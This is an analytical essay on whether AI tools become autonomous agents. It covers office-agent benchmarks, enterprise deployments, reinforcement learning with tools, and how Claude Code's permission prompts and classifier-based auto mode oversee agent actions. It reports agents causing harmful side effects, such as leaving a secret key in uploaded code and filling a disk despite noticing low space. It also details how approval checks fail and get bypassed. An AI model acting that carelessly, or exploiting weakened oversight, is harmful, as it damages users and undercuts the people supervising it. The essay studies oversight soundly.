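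The models completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

Small errors such as bad clicks add up over hundreds of steps, but the researchers mainly blamed other failures. The agents dropped requirements they had read earlier, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked and finished without checking their work. Each model spent less than 7% of its effort on finding and fixing its own mistakes. Compilers and tests do much of this checking for a coding agent, but an office agent has to choose to check its own work.

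OpenAI has since reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for its new model, in the launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. That score is not directly comparable with the 20.6% of June, because it gives partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without internet access, on a version of the test from August. The closest figure from June is 54.8%, and even that includes tasks that OpenAI left out.

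Agents that earn more partial credit don't always finish more tasks. In June, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed 13.0% of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. If all 27 checkpoints of a task counted equally, an agent that met 20 of them would earn 74%, but the company might still reject the user's expense claim. OpenAI's figures show progress between its own models on the same tasks. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while Astra needed about 40. The figures didn't include a full-completion score for Astra.

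### Newer tests

Independent researchers tested the autumn's models on shorter jobs. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks for Windows, Linux, macOS, iPhones, Android phones and the web, including 12 that involve both a desktop computer and a phone. People with basic computer skills who hadn't seen the tasks before took an average of 201 seconds and about 68 clicks, keystrokes and other steps per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that they and the three best models completed.

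| Where the task took place | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 |
| iPhone | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
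| Average of the rows | 77.3 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 58.6 |

People did about equally well on every system, but the models did better than people on Linux and much worse on Apple's systems. The older OSWorld ran mainly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, so developers may have had more practice material for Linux. If so, the gap on other systems could close quickly. The row for a desktop and phone together covers only 12 tasks, so each one is worth 8.3 points.

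Some of the failures would worry a company. In an imitation banking program, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel program, another agent made five bookings, the required number, but one was a duplicate and one of the required trips was missing. In both cases, the screen probably looked right at each step. Shen and colleagues also found that agents lost information they had copied from one program to use in another. The test gave agents only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps, so some of this forgetting may be due to the test rather than the models.

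*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) evaluates an agent's process instead of its result. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and AI judges decide whether the agent met each one. Dong checked the AI judges against human judgments. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the ordinary OSWorld. The tested models' failures included bad clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

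The newest figures come from the companies. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes that test as more than a thousand tasks from experts in 55 professional fields. The comparison again uses partial credit and covers 122 tasks for OpenAI's model and 113 for Anthropic's. Still, if the cost figure is roughly right, price will soon stop being the main reason to avoid these agents.

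According to the same announcement, the new Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five of five separate attempts. This consistency matters more than the average score to a company that runs the same monthly report through an agent, because one wrong report may be enough to make somebody check every month's.

### What ordinary companies deployed

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked people who build agents for companies what they had put into use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in regular or trial use. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields, and 80% of the builders wanted higher productivity.

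Of the 60 builders who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. By comparison, the leap-year repair described earlier took six actions, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per OSWorld 2.0 task when it could take only one at a time.

Builders in 16 of the 20 interviews had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One team's agent helps medical staff get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each part but can't skip one or add another. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment where automatic tests checked the result.

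Several of these "agents" were closer to Karnofsky's tool. One investigates faults in a company's computer systems and recommends a repair for engineers to carry out. Another can read the systems it investigates but can't change them, and writes bug reports for engineers. Both take actions to gather information, which Karnofsky allowed, and end with report().

The builders set these limits because reliability was their biggest technical worry. Coding was one of the few areas where output could be checked quickly and automatically. The insurance team might learn of a mistake only much later, through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment. So 74% of the builders who answered relied on people to judge the agent's output, often by having an expert approve it before it took effect.

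The delay from this checking mattered little, because the work wasn't urgent. About two thirds of the builders could accept a wait of minutes or longer for a response, and teams reported that agents this slow were still ten times faster than people doing the same work. Branwen's speed argument fits his example of a trading firm, which loses money every moment it waits for a person, but it applies weakly to much of the office work that companies have automated so far, such as preparing a hospital's insurance forms overnight.

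Pan and colleagues found that 83% of builders who had evaluated other ways to do the same job preferred the agent. But the sample included only people whose agents had made it into use, so it left out anyone who had tried one and given up. Only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or human work. The alternative was also ordinary software or a person working alone, not a chatbot that gives advice, so the result shows that builders preferred agents to the old way of working, but not that they preferred them to tool AI.

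The interviews date from 2025, and most teams were using models several generations older than Astra, so companies may have given their agents longer tasks since then. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had progressed more slowly than he had expected. He had a strong incentive to promote them, so his remark is more credible than most executives' statements about AI.

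### General agents or bounded services

Drexler revisited his forecast in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared. He thought its abstract picture fitted the facts well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialization easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a role with a little more training or just written instructions.

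The economics of training explain why the specialized systems he had imagined didn't appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model for one task from scratch costs $1 billion, while a general model costs $10 billion to train and another $10 million to adapt to each task. Separate models are cheaper for five tasks, but for a hundred they cost $100 billion, compared with $11 billion for the general model. Ngo had raised a similar objection in 2019.

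Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that language models had significantly weakened, though not refuted, his argument that a single general system would be too complex to build. He now thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and he considered their development likely. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an organisation of task-focused ones. He attributed the interest in such agents to things like inertia and bragging rights, and he expected the services that deal with people to become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents" while remaining easier to monitor and correct.

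Three years later, the answer depends on whether one looks at the product or its use. The products are general. Companies sell the same Astra for spreadsheets, legal work and programming, and because it can click, its makers don't have to decide in advance which software it will operate. Drexler's argument that buyers want particular results, and so have no use for general ability, is weak here because one subscription now delivers many such results.

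Companies' own systems look more like Drexler's services. The insurance agent has one job and a fixed order of work. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models without further training, so the specialization was mostly in the instructions and the surrounding software. Half of the teams combined several models, for instance a general one with one for chemistry. OpenAI also sells a version of its newest Astra set up for lawyers, which it says does better on legal assignments than the general one. Drexler was wrong in 2019 about what the services would be built from, but his description of how organisations would arrange them has held up rather well.

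Drexler's argument may have held up only because the agents were unreliable. The fixed order and the ten-step limit exist to contain mistakes, and the teams told Pan and colleagues that they were giving up some capability to do so. If an unrestricted agent made as few mistakes, many of these companies might prefer it because they would not have to design each sequence. The argument would then have described only a stage in the development of agents.

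The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect the limits to last longer. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that companies have business reasons to keep AI under control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running and monitoring machines. Companies can keep control without approving every step, for example by auditing results, limiting what a system has access to and building in automatic shutdowns, as engineers do with other machines.

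The evidence so far fits their account. Companies gave agents read-only access or the same permissions as the employee using them, and more than half of the agents Pan and colleagues surveyed served a company's own staff, where mistakes are easier to catch. When OpenAI released Astra, it left the model off for large corporate customers until an administrator enabled it. According to OpenAI, Astra also waits for the user before making consequential decisions, but goes ahead on sensible assumptions in smaller ones if the user doesn't reply.

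But this business incentive applies only to mistakes that the business notices and pays for. XLANG Lab's researchers checked some OSWorld 2.0 tasks for harmful side effects. In one, an agent uploaded a project to a shared code site as instructed but left a secret access key in one of the files, where others could copy it. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. In both cases, an employee who saw only the finished job might approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that market incentives have gaps when the harm falls on outsiders, and support regulation for that reason.

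Their argument is compatible with Branwen's while agents make frequent mistakes, but the two differ on what companies will do once mistakes become rare. If companies keep control over agents only to avoid errors, they will give up some of it as errors decline. If they also use that control to decide what they want and who is responsible, which is closer to Drexler's view, they will keep much of it. Pan and colleagues lean towards the second possibility and suggest that human involvement could last as a deliberate part of the design. Data from 2025 can't settle this, because no team had an agent reliable enough to test it.

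Outside programming, the usefulness claim has had only partial support. Companies wanted and adopted software that does the work, but mostly for short, fixed jobs with a person close by. Most still could not rely on it for the long, unsupervised jobs that would make advice look like a poor substitute.

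## Reasoning models trained with tools: whether acting made them more capable

Branwen expected that learning to act would also make a system better at thinking. If he was right, laboratories would have to build agents even if they only wanted to sell good advice, and weak demand for office agents would matter less. Since 2024 the leading laboratories have applied reinforcement learning to language models at a scale nobody had tried when he first wrote, so there is now some evidence on the question.

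### The choices Branwen had in mind

Developers have since built a counterpart to most of the choices that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits with improving thinking.

| Choice | Counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | Attention, a mechanism inside nearly all language models | Good, but models learn it by predicting text |
| How long to compute | Reasoning models, whose written working varies in length | Good |
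| What to look up and which software to run | Models that search the web and run code before answering | Good |
| What to keep in an outside memory | Notes and searchable records of earlier work in OpenAI's Codex | Good, but recent |
| Which data to learn from | Models produce their own practice attempts, on problems somebody else sets | Partial |
| How to design the network | Coding agents that help researchers | Weak |

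GPT-3 already relied on attention, although it had learned from static text and could only produce text. The argument for letting models choose their own data has the strongest mathematical support, but what the industry did matches it less well. OpenAI's model announcements from o1 in 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026 don't mention a model that requests the text it would learn most from.

### How reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model

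A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, which developers call a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and published much more about its method. Training goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model to predict text, a stage they call pre-training.
2. They give it a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical answer.
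3. The model writes several complete attempts, which differ because it picks each fragment partly at random. An early version of R1 made 16 per question, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026).
4. The program gives each attempt a reward of one if the final answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Nobody grades the working.
5. The training procedure makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.
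6. Developers repeat this over a great many problems.

For the fifth step, DeepSeek compared each attempt with the others in its group:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt's text. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

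During this training, the early version of R1 became more accurate as its answers grew longer. DeepSeek didn't reward length, but attempts in which the model rechecks its arithmetic and catches a mistake are more likely to be correct, so training makes checking more common. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. OpenAI kept most of the details private. An outside reconstruction, *o1 a technical primer*, concludes that o1 has no separate search program and that training improved a kind of search within its written reasoning.

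OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students. It also had each model answer every question 64 times and took the most common answer.

| Model | One answer per question | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Using 64 times the computation to vote among GPT-4o's answers raised its score by about four points. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one, which was rarely the case for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning enabled o1 to use more computation to reach correct answers by working longer on each attempt. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two models began from the same pre-training, so some of the difference may have another cause.

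This version of o1 read a question and wrote a long response without taking any other action, so a company that wanted to sell only answers could have had the full gain in capability.

### Putting tools inside the training

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. The training cycle stays the same, but each attempt runs inside a wrapper, so the model can search and run code as well as write out its reasoning.

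Suppose a model is asked how many numbers below 10,000 have some complicated property. In one attempt it reasons through the cases for several pages and misses one, and in another it writes three lines of Python that test every number. The second attempt gets the reward, so the model becomes more likely to write a program when it meets a counting problem. It gains nothing from running Python on a question about the causes of a war. The model learns when to use a tool as well as how to call one, whereas the fine-tuning of 2023 had mostly taught the format of the call. OpenAI's system card for the models gives examples of calls that o3 makes in the middle of its reasoning, such as cropping an image to look at part of it.

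With Python available, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME and o4-mini scored 99.5%. OpenAI warned readers not to compare these figures with the scores of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier. The questions are meant for people working with pencil and paper, and a program can solve some of them by trying every possibility.

Comparing o3 with o1 doesn't isolate the effect of the tools either, because OpenAI also used about ten times as much computation to train o3 and let it reason for longer. A clean test would need a second version of o3, trained with the same amount of reinforcement learning but only on written problems, and OpenAI didn't mention one in its announcement.

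There is better evidence that running code helps a model that has already finished its training. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants could submit 50 programs per problem. The system wrote many more candidates than that and chose among them partly by running them on test cases, some of which it had written, and partly with a learned scoring program. It scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The same model produced the 213 and the 362, so the whole difference between them comes from extra attempts and the contest's own checking.

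### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking such comparison concerns GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI released the model in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it takes.

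ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a wrapper called the Standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter harness. They differ in what the model can remember from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses older material when the conversation gets long.

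If Astra works out on move 12 that a blue tile reverses the controls, in the Standard harness it has to write the rule down, or it may have to discover it again on move 30. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning that led to the discovery. The table shows Astra's score and the cost of the whole test at each level of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model should work before each reply.

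| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
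| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and a preserved memory than with maximum effort and no preserved memory. In the Standard harness, more effort mostly helped, probably because the model had to redo reasoning it had lost. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored nearly the same at every effort setting. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

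The gap measures the value of memory. It doesn't show whether learning by acting made Astra more intelligent or whether agents have an advantage over tools, because both columns show the same trained model playing the games. Memory is on Branwen's list, but Branwen expected programs to gain by choosing what to store. Astra had more of that choice in the Standard harness, where it did worse, and gained when the software kept nearly everything.

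The gap also shows how easily a harness can distort a comparison between models. In its launch table, OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the Standard harness. With both models in that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Another result is more favourable to Branwen. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage, because brute-force programs typically need many more moves than a person does. Astra apparently chose moves that revealed the rules quickly, which is what Branwen meant by a learner that picks its own examples. It could not have worked out what an unlabelled control did by reasoning alone. However, the games have fixed rules and a clear end, and a competitor may have practised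 on similar ones, since the foundation publishes some of them.

In a third wrapper, where Astra could also run code, it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, then separate programs for combat, moving patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, partly because the human players had no computer to help them.

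### Barak's intelligence forklift

The case against Branwen doesn't deny any of this. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, set it out in May 2023 in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*. His example is the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but when he drives a forklift he is stronger than she is, even though the forklift has no aims of its own. He thinks intelligence, like strength, can belong to a combination of a person and a machine.

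Barak compares the pre-trained language model, which only learns to continue a piece of text, to a forklift. He argues that almost any problem can be posed as continuing a text. A good enough model could read a year's physics papers and write the next one, and it would still be a general problem-solver with no goals. Someone can turn it into an agent by adding a thin layer on top, through written instructions or a little reinforcement learning. For an agent that trades stocks using GPT-4, Barak thought the pre-trained model would account for about 99.9% of the computation.

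When a reader cited Branwen's essay, Barak answered that he wasn't defending the position Branwen attacked. He agreed that people would build agents, that agents would be useful and that humans wouldn't need to approve everything. But he disagreed about where the intelligence comes from. He argued that a model's ability grows with the computation that goes into it, and that a developer can't run trillions of training steps if each has to wait for an action to succeed or fail. Predicting existing text has no such delay.

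Another commenter objected that the two develop together in practice, because training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks also teaches it a good deal about the world, and prediction eventually produces agency if the text includes records of agents at work. The commenter added that a system that predicts well is easy to turn into an agent, as Auto-GPT had just shown. This last point is the wrapping claim, which Barak had already accepted. The point about text is stronger, because people wrote most of it after trying things and seeing what happened, so a model that has never acted can still learn a great deal from their experience.

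General knowledge is the strongest evidence for Barak's view. GPT-3 and GPT-4 could discuss Greek philosophy, particle physics and pop music before anyone had trained them to use a computer. Programs that had learned mainly by acting were very narrow, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Google DeepMind's programs became superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child, and training on one Atari game usually made a program worse at learning another. AlphaGo, Branwen's best example of the benefits of acting, therefore shows depth in a single game.

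### What reinforcement learning costs

Barak's figure of 99.9% soon went out of date. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. But in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had spent as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. If that is right, pre-training's share had fallen to about half at one laboratory a little over two years after Barak gave his figure.

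A model doesn't learn equally from every unit of computation, however. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Bits per sample*, separates two reasons:

```
information per unit of computation
  = samples per unit of computation × information per sample
```

In pre-training, every token is a sample, because the model predicts it and then learns what it really was. In reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. That result is worth at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ord's estimates give these totals:

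| Kind of training | Tokens per sample | Information per sample | Information per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, after the early stages | 1 | about 3 bits | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on hard written problems | more than 10,000 | at most 1 bit | below 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on agent tasks lasting an hour or more | about 1,000,000 | at most 1 bit | about 0.000001 bits |

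So even a laboratory that divides its computation equally probably gets most of what its models know from text. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either case. Developers can also reward partial success, which conveys more than one bit. And knowing whether a repair worked may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

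In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from later in 2025, Ord looked at results instead of theoretical limits. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed that using 100 times more computation to answer questions raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so matching the first would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

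The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used for training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or 9%. Once the two use the same amount, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord concluded that laboratories had nearly used up the gains that required little extra computation. Branwen conceded that agents could need much more computation to train, but he expected their advantage to grow as computers improved. If Ord is right, a language model's gains from reinforcement learning become more expensive just as the laboratories start to spend heavily on it.

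*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, disputes some of this. Ord read his slopes from a few points on company charts. In a separate study, one training algorithm improved more than twice as steeply as the method DeepSeek used, though at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI therefore treats the figure of 10,000 with caution.

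Ord's theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks on this point. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more computation for the same gain, a graph of performance against computation (on a logarithmic scale) would shift sideways but keep its slope. The slope becomes shallower only if each sample takes more computation as training continues. This happens when the model's reasoning grows longer, as it did for R1, but that may explain only part of the difference.

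### Learning to act, acting, and thinking for longer

Ord and Epoch AI agree that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting a model reason at greater length. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which he thinks is close to its starting point. Sonnet 3.7 did only somewhat better when both wrote answers of the same length. The larger gain came from using about 30 times as many tokens, which the model couldn't do well before training.

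Extra computation explains only part of the improvement. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that earlier models couldn't finish with any amount of computation, including many of the long software tasks used by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. But it also notes that models are rapidly improving at what they can work out without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. That improvement looks more like Barak's forklift getting bigger.

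Taking actions during use helps a model most when it lacks a piece of information, such as today's price, the result of a long calculation or what a control does in an unfamiliar game. Getting that information doesn't always require an agent. Karnofsky's idea of a tool allowed it to fetch data through safe actions, and a system that can only search, calculate and display an answer would keep much of the benefit. It would fall behind an agent when the only way to find out is to change something that matters, such as a live computer system. It would then have to ask a person to make the change and wait for the result, so it could learn the same thing but more slowly.

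The evidence about acting during training is the thinnest. Training with tools taught o3 to use them well, and habits such as checking a result might carry over to questions it answers without them, though by Ord's argument they could stay narrow. Astra can't settle the question, because OpenAI credits it to advances in both pre-training and reinforcement learning without saying how much each contributed. As with AlphaGo, a laboratory could also train a model by letting it act and still sell only its advice.

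The claim that acting makes models more capable therefore holds in Branwen's broad sense, in which a model acts whenever it chooses how to use its computation. But a tool AI can make those choices too, and the published comparisons don't show that a model has to act on the world to become better at thinking.

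## Claude Code's permission prompts: whether people still approve each step

A model that has learned by acting can still wait for a person's approval before each action it takes for a customer. Branwen expected people to stop approving each step, because waiting for them holds the software back more as it improves. Anthropic's Claude Code is a good test of this because it initially asked permission for nearly everything, and the company has published figures on how users responded.

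### How Claude Code asks

Early versions of Claude Code asked the user before changing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The leap-year repair described earlier would have needed approval five times, for two edits and three runs of the tests, but not for opening the file. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that users could not start a large job and walk away, because the program would soon stop to wait for an answer.

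Users could tell Claude Code not to ask again about a particular kind of command, or they could switch to another mode. These are the main ones:

| Mode | What happens without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and running commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also editing, moving and deleting files in the project folder |
| Plan | Research only, until the user approves a written plan |
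| Auto | Whatever a second model judges acceptable |
| Bypass | Nearly everything |

Auto mode is the newest permission mode. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, such as one that forbids a certain command. It then allows most reading and most edits in the project folder. A second model, the classifier, compares every other action with what the user asked for. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to a live system. When it blocks an action, the main model receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

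Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a program instead of a person decides whether to approve Claude Code's actions, as an option in the first half of 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans, and by late November it was the default on every plan in the terminal and in one popular code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American medical-privacy law still start in Manual, the earlier default, which asks a person.

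### Approving and stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) showed what users did before that change, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the API, which other companies use to build their own agents. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for the 998,481 tool calls they sampled from the API, they couldn't tell which belonged to the same job. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the records, and they could check its judgments only against internal data.

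People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February publication had averaged about five a day. Some of these enthusiasts may have trusted the agent from the start, while more cautious users may have left or worked less. Anthropic also notes that some people were changing a default they disliked. The figures therefore don't show how much any one user's trust grew.

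More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn here runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift in supervision from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

Someone who approves each step can refuse a wrong edit before it happens, while someone who only watches has to notice the edit and be able to undo it. Catching and undoing mistakes usually works for code on a separate branch, which is why Anthropic cautions that the shift from approving to watching may be slower, or look different, in work where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

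Interruptions are also only a rough measure of how closely users were watching. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering. The rise to 9% is good evidence that these users were still at the keyboard, but weaker evidence that they were checking as carefully as someone who reads each command.

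Most turns were short enough that the user could easily stay at the keyboard. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. But the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. It grew smoothly, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

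On the API, the researchers found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. This drop is what the approval claim predicts, since harder tasks have more steps that would have to wait for approval. Most of the work on the API was low-risk, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

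### What the prompts caught

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published when the default changed in August, reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 97% of the proposed commands were harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97% too.

To separate the two explanations, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

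The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they probably paid less attention than they would have at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells models meant to run for hours. It says auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, though teams that were already busier may have been more likely to adopt it. Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

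Many users had stopped approving each step before Anthropic introduced the automatic check. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode, and about 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. These users had little or no checking before the automatic check. OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic review mode, so a company that insisted on prompts would have been competing with products that didn't.

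Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39% of the written plans that Claude asked them to approve. For a permission prompt, the user has to judge whether one command is safe. It nearly always is, and checking is often tedious. A plan describes what the user is about to get, and only the user knows whether they want it, as with the toll roads in Karnofsky's Google Maps example. This fits Drexler's argument that oversight is valuable because people are still deciding what they want, though he was writing about far more important decisions.

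### When a check is worth the time

A check pays for itself when the errors it catches would have cost more than the reviewer's time:

```
p × c × L  >  t × w

p = chance that the action is wrong
c = share of wrong actions the reviewer catches
L = cost of a wrong action that goes through
t = time the check takes
w = cost of the reviewer's time
```

Here are two examples. All the numbers are invented.

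| | Bank transfer | Code edit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong | 0.5% | 5% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 50% |
| Cost of an error that goes through | $10,000 | $1 |
| Expected saving per check | $40 | 2.5 cents |
| Time per check | 3 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Cost of that time at $60 an hour | $3 | 50 cents |

The agent gets edits wrong ten times as often as transfers, yet checking saves money only on transfers. A bad edit costs only a dollar because the tests expose it and the agent repairs it a minute later. There is no such test for a payment, and the money may not come back. With these numbers, checking transfers would save money until the agent got fewer than about one in 2,700 wrong. Checking edits would only break even if every edit were wrong.

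The share of errors caught matters as much as the other terms, and the tester study suggests that it falls when prompts are frequent. If the person checking transfers caught 5% of errors instead of 80%, the expected saving would drop to $2.50, less than the cost of three minutes of their time. A tired reviewer would probably also spend less time, so the check might still save more than it costs, but 19 out of 20 wrong transfers would go through. A company that wants its approvals to catch errors therefore has a reason to ask for fewer of them.

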